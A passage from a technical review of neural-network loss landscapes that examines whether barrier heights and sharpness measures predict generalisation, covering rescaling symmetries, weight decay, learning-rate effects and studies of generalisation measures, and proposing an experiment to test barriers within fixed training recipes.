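All these networks have the same test error, so neither the eigenvalue nor the straight-line barrier says anything about generalisation here.

Zhao and colleagues prove that this happens in much larger networks. If the activation between the last two layers allows rescaling and some choice of parameters fits the training data perfectly, then there are pairs of zero-loss networks with arbitrarily high barriers on the straight line between them, even though a path of zero loss also connects each pair. Under a mild extra condition, renumbering the neurons between the last two layers does not remove these barriers. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether renumbering neurons elsewhere could.

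These barriers can grow without limit only because the weights can. If no weight in the example may exceed 10, the pair of positive settings with the highest barrier is (0.1, 10) and (10, 0.1), and that barrier is about 300. Zhao and colleagues prove that the barrier between rescaled copies of a network is bounded whenever the size of each layer is bounded. They also suggest that SGD may reach only a small part of the set of minima, which would explain why researchers often find low straight-line barriers in practice.

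Rescaling is probably a small problem for the text classifiers of Juneja and colleagues, because they all started from the same pretrained weights and fine-tuning usually moves weights only a little. It is a greater concern for networks trained from separate random starts or with different recipes. Balancing each network's layers before measuring the barrier would remove this source of error, just as matching neurons removes differences in their order.

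### Weight decay and path searches

Under weight decay, rescaled copies no longer have the same loss. Suppose the penalty in the example is 0.0025(a² + b²), which adds 0.005 at (1, 1) and 0.25 at (10, 0.1). The valley floor now slopes, so (10, 0.1) is no longer a minimum. The path barrier from (10, 0.1) to (−1, −1) is about 0.25, compared with 0.495 from (1, 1), so rescaling has roughly halved it.

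The same slope weakens the objection to sharpness. Training with weight decay moves the network towards the copy with a = b, which is also the flattest, so the lopsided copies become less relevant. *Flatness is a False Friend* seems to conclude the opposite, that weight decay should make minima sharper by Hessian-based measures. Both effects can occur together, because weight decay favours a flat copy of any given function but also favours functions with smaller outputs. Under cross-entropy, smaller outputs keep the training loss, and usually the curvature, further from zero.

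Changing coordinates raises a similar difficulty. If w = u³, a penalty on w² becomes a penalty on u⁶. Path barriers stay the same if the penalty is converted this way, but somebody training in u would normally penalise u², which gives a different loss surface with different barriers. Barannikov and colleagues used weight decay in their 2026 CIFAR-10 and SVHN runs. If their recorded losses include the penalty, their bars are invariant only under coordinate changes that keep the same penalty.

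In practice, a path search gives only an upper bound on the barrier, and the proof applies only to the true barrier. The 2020 search by Barannikov and colleagues uses straight lines, gradients and right angles, all of which depend on the coordinates. Their 2026 search allows only one bend in the path. In the example, the best path with one bend from (1, 1) to (100, 0.01) still peaks at about 0.25, although the true barrier is zero. A large network has more directions in which a path could avoid such a peak, but a search may not find them. Rescaling a network may therefore change the measured bar, even though it cannot change the true one.

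Invariance is not evidence that a quantity predicts generalisation error. The training loss at a minimum is unchanged by any continuous change of coordinates and, without weight decay, by any weight symmetry, but it predicts test error poorly among networks that fit their training data almost perfectly.

### Repairing sharpness

Several groups have tried to remove the objection by building the size of the weights into the measure. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, choose one layer, with a row of weights w_s for each neuron, and compute

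relative flatness = Σ over pairs s, s′ of (w_s · w_s′) × tr(H_s,s′)

where H_s,s′ contains the second derivatives with respect to rows s and s′. (A higher value means a sharper minimum.) If the layer has a single neuron, this is the squared size of its weights times the trace of its Hessian. In the two-weight example, the value for weight b is b² × a², which is 1 at (1, 1), at (10, 0.1) and at every other copy.

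There is a reason to expect this quantity to matter for generalisation. Let φ be the features that enter the chosen layer. For any matrix A,

w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ

so changing the features has the same effect on the output as changing the weights in proportion to their size. A network that tolerates such weight changes also tolerates small changes in its features, and new examples have features slightly different from those of the training examples. From this, Petzka and colleagues derive that the generalisation gap is at most about δ²/(2m) times the relative flatness, where m is the number of features and δ is the relative size of the feature changes.

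The result requires that the training examples represent the data well and that small changes in the features do not change the correct label. Petzka and colleagues tested the second condition on artificial data, using 100 datasets of 500 examples for each degree of separation between the classes. The correlation between relative flatness and the generalisation gap weakened as the classes moved closer together, and eventually disappeared.

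Petzka and colleagues also prove a bound that does not assume representative data, but it shrinks very slowly as the training set grows, in proportion to n^(−2/(4+m)), where n is the number of training examples and m the number of features. With 100 features, the bound is only 19% lower for 50,000 examples than for one. They acknowledge this dependence on the number of features and expect real data to behave much better than the worst case.

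Their main experiment used 110 small image networks trained on CIFAR-10. Relative flatness correlated with the generalisation gap better than the Hessian trace, the size of the weights, a PAC-Bayes measure or the Fisher–Rao norm. Of these five measures, rescaling leaves only relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm unchanged, yet the Fisher–Rao norm had the weakest correlation. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes another measure that is invariant to rescaling but not to general changes of coordinates, also notes that measures with the same invariance can differ in how well they track generalisation.

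The 110 networks differed in learning rate, batch size and optimiser as well as in their starting weights, so the experiment does not show that relative flatness can rank networks trained in the same way. The later results described above are less favourable. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, the more accurate SAM networks were sharper as measured by relative flatness, and the adaptive sharpness measure of Andriushchenko and colleagues did no better among ImageNet transformers.

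Another approach is to state the rule for measuring distance in weight space and convert it along with the weights. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) credits a 2023 paper by Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig with showing that this removes the coordinate problem. In the example with w = u³, a small step in u at u = 2 is a step 12 times as long in w. Squared distances therefore grow by a factor of 144, as the curvature does, so curvature per unit of squared distance stays at 1.

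Converting the rule correctly does not solve the rescaling problem, because (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) still have different curvatures if one measures distance in the ordinary way. The rule itself has to depend on what the network does. Ahmed and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix G, which records how much the network's predicted probabilities change when its weights change, and define

Riemannian sharpness = tr(G⁻¹H)

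They prove that this number survives smooth changes of the weights that preserve the function, if G has an inverse. But moving along a rescaling path does not change the predictions, so G is zero in that direction and has no inverse. The proof therefore does not cover the networks for which Dinh and colleagues raised the objection. In the two-weight example, with the usual Gaussian model for squared error, G equals H wherever the loss is zero. If we leave out the level direction, the sharpness is 1 at every minimum, so it is invariant but cannot distinguish one minimum from another.

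In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonal of G and add a small constant so that they can divide by it. They acknowledge that the resulting estimate is not fully invariant, though it changes less under rescaling than the Hessian trace does. These are their results for a small network on CIFAR-10, averaged over three seeds:

| Training | Test accuracy | Riemannian sharpness | Hessian trace |
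|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 32 | 77.3% | 128,412 | 299 |
| SGD, batches of 128 | 80.3% | 386,247 | 826 |
| SGD, batches of 512 | 76.6% | 802,797 | 1,659 |
| Adam, batches of 128 | 79.4% | 226,738 | 1,158 |

Among the SGD networks, Riemannian sharpness is always between 429 and 484 times the Hessian trace, so both measures rank the networks in the same order, which does not match their order of accuracy. With batches of 128, SGD was more accurate than Adam and had the lower Hessian trace, but Adam had the lower Riemannian sharpness, so only the Hessian trace ranked the two correctly. When Ahmed and colleagues varied the learning rate instead, the highest rate gave the lowest Riemannian sharpness and the worst accuracy, 60.9%. They attribute this to unstable training. On handwritten digits, networks with lower Riemannian sharpness were more accurate across the three batch sizes, but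 the Hessian trace gave the same ranking.

They also present a PAC-Bayes bound that is supposed to show that flatter minima generalise better. But the sharpness is in the denominator of the published formula, so the bound on the generalisation gap gets smaller as the minimum gets sharper.

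## Whether the barrier or the training recipe does the predicting

Most of the evidence linking higher barriers to higher test error comes from comparing networks that differ in architecture or training recipe. A low learning rate, narrow layers or a lack of shortcut connections may have raised the barriers and the test error separately. If so, barrier height would not help to choose between two networks with the same architecture and training recipe.

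### Why small learning rates generalise worse

This objection applies to the learning-rate experiment of Barannikov and colleagues, because its accuracy gap has an explanation that does not involve barriers. In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) attribute such gaps to the order in which a network learns different patterns.

One paper describes training data in which 20% of the examples contain only a noisy pattern, 20% only a memorisable one, and 60% both. A straight boundary separates the classes in the noisy pattern, but a network needs many examples to place it well. The memorisable pattern comes in only a few forms, so a network can learn it from a few examples, but no straight boundary separates its classes.

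With a small learning rate, the network quickly learns the memorisable pattern. It can then label every example that contains this pattern, so those examples have little further effect on its weights. It learns the noisy pattern from the remaining 20% of examples. With a large learning rate, the updates are too noisy for the network to keep the precise arrangement of neurons that the memorisable pattern requires. It first learns the noisy pattern from every example that contains it, which is 80% of the training set, and learns the memorisable pattern after the rate drops. Both networks reach a low training loss, but the one trained with the large initial rate has used four times as many examples to learn the noisy pattern.

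Li, Wei and Ma prove a version of this for two-layer networks. With N training examples and a noisy pattern of d dimensions, a large initial learning rate reduces the test error by a factor of roughly √(d/N), ignoring logarithms.

They also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by adding a small patch that a network can easily memorise. About 64% of the training images had both a photograph and a patch, 20% had only the photograph, and 16% had only the patch. A wide ResNet with a small learning rate memorised the patch very quickly, while one with a large initial rate ignored it until the rate dropped. The small-rate network reached 70% accuracy on clean photographs, compared with about 83% after training at a small rate on the ordinary dataset. (The altered dataset also has 16% fewer photographs, but that probably explains little of the drop.)

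In another experiment, they kept the small learning rate and added random noise inside the network, which they reduced during training. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 rose by 4.72 percentage points. If loss barcodes computed for such networks still had long bars despite the higher accuracy, long bars would be a sign of a small learning rate and not of poor generalisation.

The learning rate can even affect test loss on a surface that has no barriers. Nakkiran (2020), in *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems*, shows this with a model that has two weights, β₁ and β₂, each used for one of two kinds of input. New data contain both kinds equally often, but a training set of three examples may well contain two of the first kind and one of the second. If both weights should equal 1, the losses are

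training loss = ⅔(β₁ − 1)² + ⅓(β₂ − 1)²

test loss = ½(β₁ − 1)² + ½(β₂ − 1)²

The training loss is convex. Suppose training starts with both weights at zero and stops when the training loss reaches 0.01. Very small steps correct β₁ faster than β₂, so most of the remaining error is in β₂, and the test loss is 0.0146. If the first step instead has a learning rate of 1.5, β₂ goes from 0 to exactly 1, while β₁ overshoots to 2. Small steps then correct β₁, and the test loss at the same stopping point is 0.0075. Using only small steps nearly doubles the test loss, although no barrier separates the two solutions.

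Real networks have many basins, as Nakkiran acknowledges, and the learning rate also affects barriers in these networks. In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a fixed rate. They then continued training copies of it at various smaller rates and measured straight-line barriers between the resulting networks. Initial rates slightly too high for training to converge gave the best test accuracy and almost no barriers. Even higher initial rates reduced test accuracy and produced barriers in training error.

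So far, low barriers go with good accuracy. But runs that started at a low learning rate and continued at an even lower one also had no barriers between them, and they generalised worse. Here the barrier showed whether the copies had stayed in the same basin, not how well that basin generalised. These copies shared their early training, so independently trained networks may behave differently. *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* (2022) compares solutions trained at different learning rates and finds high barriers between them.

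### How two recipes can create a correlation

The following invented example has eight networks of one architecture, four trained with recipe A and four with recipe B.

| Recipe | Bar length | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 19% |
| A | 0.02 | 21% |
| A | 0.04 | 19% |
| A | 0.04 | 21% |
| B | 0.10 | 27% |
| B | 0.10 | 29% |
| B | 0.12 | 27% |
| B | 0.12 | 29% |

Across all eight networks, the correlation between bar length and test error is 0.94. Within each recipe it is exactly zero, so the bars don't help in choosing between two networks with the same recipe. Between an A network and a B network, picking the one with the shorter bar always gives the right answer, but so does picking A without looking at the bars.

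A zero correlation within recipes does not completely rule out an effect of barriers, because recipe A could lower test error by leading training to minima with lower barriers. But then higher barriers should also go with higher test error within each recipe, unless barrier heights there vary too little for the effect to show.

### Barcodes across architectures and datasets

Besides the learning-rate experiment, Barannikov and colleagues computed barcodes for a range of other networks, but they compared bars with test error in only one of these cases.

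| Networks | Data | Result | Test error compared with bars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2 to 8 layers | MNIST and FMNIST (images of clothing) | shorter bars in deeper networks | no |
| Convolutional, 1 to 3 convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | lower saddles with more layers or channels | no |
| The same kind, with and without batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | lower minima and saddles with it | no |
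| ResNets of 20, 56 and 110 layers, with and without shortcuts | CIFAR-10 | bars fall with depth if there are shortcuts, and rise if there are none | yes, as averages for each architecture |
| Wide ResNet, 17 million weights | CIFAR-100 | one barcode for five networks | no, though the paper lists their average accuracy |
| GPT, 10 million weights | OSCAR (text in many languages) | high barriers between two groups of minima | no |

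The fully connected networks had 32 neurons in each layer, and the researchers trained ten of each depth. The convolutional networks were also small, with 7,000 to 117,000 weights. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using averages over each batch, lowered both the minima and the saddles, so it did not necessarily shorten the bars.

Barannikov and colleagues give a theoretical reason why larger networks have lower saddles. Adding a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero makes a small network larger without changing its loss, so every path through the small network's weight space is still available in the larger one. The extra weights may also open up lower paths.

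The argument applies to saddle height but not directly to bar length. If a minimum at 0.05 has a saddle at 0.30, its bar has length 0.25. In the larger network, the saddle cannot be above 0.30, but the minimum may fall to 0.01, so the bar could grow to 0.29. The argument also covers only minima that come from those of the smaller network, and training may find others.

More importantly, this argument doesn't depend on generalisation, since it also holds when every training label is random and no network can generalise. Extra width can therefore lower the saddles by one mechanism and the test error by another. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* finds a similar effect of width on straight-line barriers, which fall almost to zero in wide enough networks even without matching the neurons.

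The ResNet comparison is the one that includes test error. It also covers a version of the 56-layer network with twice the width.

| Network | Shortcuts | Training loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers | yes | 0.011 | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| 56 layers | yes | 0.002 | 100.0% | 94.0% |
| 110 layers | yes | 0.001 | 100.0% | 94.1% |
| 56 layers, double width | yes | 0.001 | 100.0% | 95.0% |
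| 20 layers | no | 0.017 | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| 56 layers | no | 0.016 | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| 110 layers | no | 0.153 | 94.9% | 82.6% |
| 56 layers, double width | no | 0.002 | 100.0% | 92.0% |

Extra depth raised test accuracy and shortened the bars in the networks with shortcuts, but lowered accuracy and lengthened the bars in the plain ones. Doubling the width raised accuracy and shortened the bars in both types of network. These results are better evidence than the learning-rate experiment, because depth alone cannot explain a pattern that reverses when the shortcuts are removed.

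But deep plain networks are also hard to train, which could explain both their long bars and their low test accuracy. The 110-layer plain network, which had the longest bars and the lowest test accuracy, fit even its training data poorly. Its training loss was about 120 times that of the 110-layer network with shortcuts, so the problem was visible without a barcode. Across all eight architectures, training loss alone has a Spearman correlation of about 0.90 with test error. The presence of shortcuts alone also separates the four most accurate architectures from the other four.

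The bars did improve on training loss in one comparison. The plain networks with 20 and 56 layers had almost the same training loss, but the deeper one had longer bars and was 2.5 points less accurate. (Training accuracy also puts these two in the right order, though only just.)

The path search may have exaggerated the differences. For each architecture, Barannikov and colleagues trained the bend in the path with the same procedure as the network itself. If that procedure trains deep plain networks poorly, it will probably also be bad at finding a low path between two of them.

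The wide ResNets on CIFAR-100 were all trained with the same recipe, so in principle they could show whether the bars can be used to rank networks by generalisation error when the recipe is fixed. But there were only five networks, which give four finite bars, and their test accuracies differed little (mean 77.9%, standard deviation 0.27 points).

The GPT result is more interesting because the differences were large. Barannikov and colleagues trained four copies that differed only in random seed, and they ended at two distinct levels of training loss. Further training did not bring the worse copies down to the lower level. Paths from the higher minima to the lower ones still had high barriers when the budget for finding those paths was five times what training had needed.

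All four copies were trained with the same recipe, so the recipe cannot explain this difference. But without test-loss figures, the experiment does not show that the barriers predict generalisation. The dataset had 100 million training examples, ten for every weight in the model, so the copies with higher training loss probably had higher test loss too. In that case, the worse copies could have been identified from their training loss alone.

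The barriers also may not be real. Barannikov and colleagues say only that a low path is much harder to find, or may not exist. Yao and colleagues used a layer-wise search on NanoCLIP, but nobody seems to have tried it on these GPT models.

### Barriers between the start and end of training

Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, varied data, initialisation, optimiser and architecture to see whether barriers changed along with test accuracy. They measured the loss along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its final weights, mostly for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and counted any rise as a barrier. They also moved one block of layers at a time from its initial to its final weights, keeping the rest of the network in its final state.

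Researchers had often taken a line without barriers as a sign that a network was easy to train. The results show no consistent link with test accuracy. These are seven of the changes they tried:

| Change | Effect on barriers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on ImageNet | none on the line | higher |
| Starting from a network that has memorised random labels, without weight decay | higher | lower |
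| Less training data | none on the line, or lower in single blocks | lower |
| No random flips or crops of the training images | lower in single blocks | lower |
| Smaller initial learning rate for blocks with barriers | removed | lower |
| More layers | higher in single blocks | higher |
| No batch normalisation | none on the line | lower |

The first two changes fit the idea that barriers predict poor accuracy, and the other five contradict it. A researcher could have concluded that barriers predict poor accuracy or the opposite, depending on whether they had varied only the initialisation or only the data.

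Reducing the initial learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 in the blocks with barriers eliminated the barriers but lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 90.1%. Reducing it only in the other blocks lowered accuracy to 91.8%, so the high rate mattered more for accuracy in the blocks with barriers.

Vlaar and Frankle also tested whether barriers depend on how far the weights move during training, a link made in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021). With fixed learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the weights moved by 1.03, 0.88 and 0.22 times their initial size. If distance caused barriers, the highest rate should have been the most likely to produce one, but the loss failed to fall steadily along the line only at the middle rate. The middle rate also gave the best accuracy.

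In one part of their study, Vlaar and Frankle held the training recipe fixed. Without weight decay, some random seeds produced barriers and others did not. They describe barriers in such cases as unrelated to accuracy, but do not give figures for individual runs.

These results don't apply directly to barriers between minima, because the starting point is an untrained network with a high loss and most of the curves show test loss instead of training loss. The results do show that the relation between a barrier and test accuracy can change sign depending on what the researcher varies, so evidence from varying one thing is not enough to show that barrier height predicts generalisation error.

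### How researchers have tested other measures

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures other than barrier height, including sharpness and the size of the weights. They had to allow for factors that could affect both a measure and generalisation error.

"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" (Jiang et al., 2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, learning rate, weight decay, optimiser, depth, width and dropout (how often training randomly switches off neurons). That makes 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Training stopped when the cross-entropy reached 0.01, so that differences in training loss would have little influence on the results. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

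Their simplest score is the Kendall rank correlation τ between a measure and the generalisation gap across all the networks. A second score, Ψ, compares only networks that differ in a single setting. It averages the correlation over all values of the other settings, and then over the seven settings. A measure that depended only on a network's depth would have a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11, because it could not rank networks of the same depth.

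Sharpness did best overall. Its most successful version counts a network as sharp if changes that are small relative to the size of its weights can push the training error above 10%. This version had a τ of 0.484 and a Ψ of 0.516. An older version that ignores the size of individual weights had a Ψ of 0.398, and it ranked networks in the wrong order when only dropout varied.

Jiang and colleagues also calculated how well the training setting alone ranks the networks by generalisation, using the order researchers would normally expect, for example that networks trained with higher learning rates generalise better.

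| Setting that varies | Correlation using sharpness | Correlation using the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.652 |
| Dropout | 0.148 | 0.969 |
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.733 |
| Depth | 0.824 | 0.909 |
| Optimiser | 0.297 | −0.055 |
| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| Width | 0.269 | 0.171 |

The settings have an average correlation of 0.59, slightly higher than the 0.52 for sharpness, the best measure. On average, then, sharpness predicted no better than knowing which setting had changed and in which direction. The comparison is a little unfair to sharpness, which is a single number, whereas the right-hand column uses seven separate rules based on experience. But it is the relevant comparison for somebody who already knows the training recipe.

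A third score tests for a common cause more directly. It is the share of the uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger gap that a measure removes when up to two of the settings are already known, taken in the worst case. Sharpness removed 5.4%, and a random measure removed almost nothing. For comparison, the true gap would remove 5.0% if random errors of about five percentage points were added to it.

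This suggests that sharpness carries some information beyond what any two settings provide. Jiang and colleagues could not hold all seven settings fixed, because that would leave no differences to predict. They repeated the experiment five times, but used the repeats to check that the scores were stable, not to rank networks with identical settings. So even this study does not show whether sharpness can rank networks trained with the same recipe.

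Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) object that a measure's average performance hides its failures, so they judged each measure by its worst test. They tested 24 generalisation measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN while varying learning rate, depth, width and the amount of training data. Each test compared two set-ups that differed in one respect. They trained ten networks per set-up and compared each network with all ten from the other set-up, which gave 100 pairs. They then recorded how often a measure ranked a pair wrongly, ignoring differences in generalisation too small to distinguish from chance.

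None of the 24 measures did better than a coin flip by this standard, because each had at least one test in which it ranked every pair wrongly. A flatness measure that accounts for the size of the weights worked well when depth increased from three to four, but failed completely from four to five. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. Width was hard to study because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference in generalisation large enough to count.

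Judging a measure by its worst result is severe, because one that works in nine tests out of ten could still be useful. But a complete failure across ten networks on each side of a change means that the measure and the generalisation gap moved in opposite directions by more than chance, as barriers and test error did for several of the changes that Vlaar and Frankle tried.

### What a test of barriers would need

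Nobody seems to have tested barriers in this way. Jiang and colleagues considered only measures computable from a single network, and Dziugaite and colleagues took their measures from that list. Yang and colleagues did not check whether barriers improved predictions once the training settings were known, and neither did Li and colleagues in their graph-network test.

One likely reason is the amount of computation required. The first study has 2,187 networks, 243 for each of nine combinations of depth and width. Joining every pair of networks with the same depth and width would require 264,627 paths. Since optimising a path takes about as long as training a network, this would take about 121 times as much computation as the original training.

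A smaller experiment could answer the main question:

1. Choose one architecture and 12 recipes that differ in learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Train ten networks with each recipe and stop them all at the same training loss.
2. Search for paths between all 120 networks, including those with different recipes. This takes 7,140 paths, which is feasible for a small ResNet. Repeat some searches with another method to see how far the results depend on the search.
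3. Compute the bar length of each network, and also its average path barrier to a fixed group of reference networks, which is less sensitive to tiny differences in training loss.
4. Record the sharpness and exact training loss of each network, so that barriers have to compete with measures that are easier to compute.
5. Check whether networks with higher barriers have higher test error than others with the same recipe.

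The last step amounts to fitting

test error = aᵢ + b × barrier + noise

where aᵢ is a separate constant for each recipe i. These constants absorb everything that the recipe explains by itself. If b is clearly above zero, barriers help to predict which of two networks with the same recipe generalises better. In the invented example with recipes A and B, b is zero despite the overall correlation of 0.94.

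One could also use the same 120 networks to study how barriers behave across recipes, by comparing recipes that differ in a single setting, as Dziugaite and colleagues did, and reporting the worst result as well as the average. Each additional architecture would need its own set of paths.

With 120 networks, a correlation of about 0.2 within recipes would be distinguishable from chance. The learning-rate experiment had only seven finite bars per group, so the correlation within a group would have had to be about 0.75.

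The barrier can also only predict test error if the networks really differ in it. In the annealed CIFAR-10 group, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points, which implies a typical difference of about 0.35 points between two networks. If exactly one of the two is right on 10% of the 10,000 test images, the random choice of images alone gives the difference in their accuracy a standard error of about 0.32 points. Most of the variation within that group could therefore be noise that no barrier could predict.

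Training on 5,000 of the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and testing on the other 55,000 would cut this error by more than half. Networks trained on so few images would probably also differ more between seeds. Another option is to look for recipes where the seed makes a large difference, as it did for the GPT models, and compare only networks that reach the same training loss.
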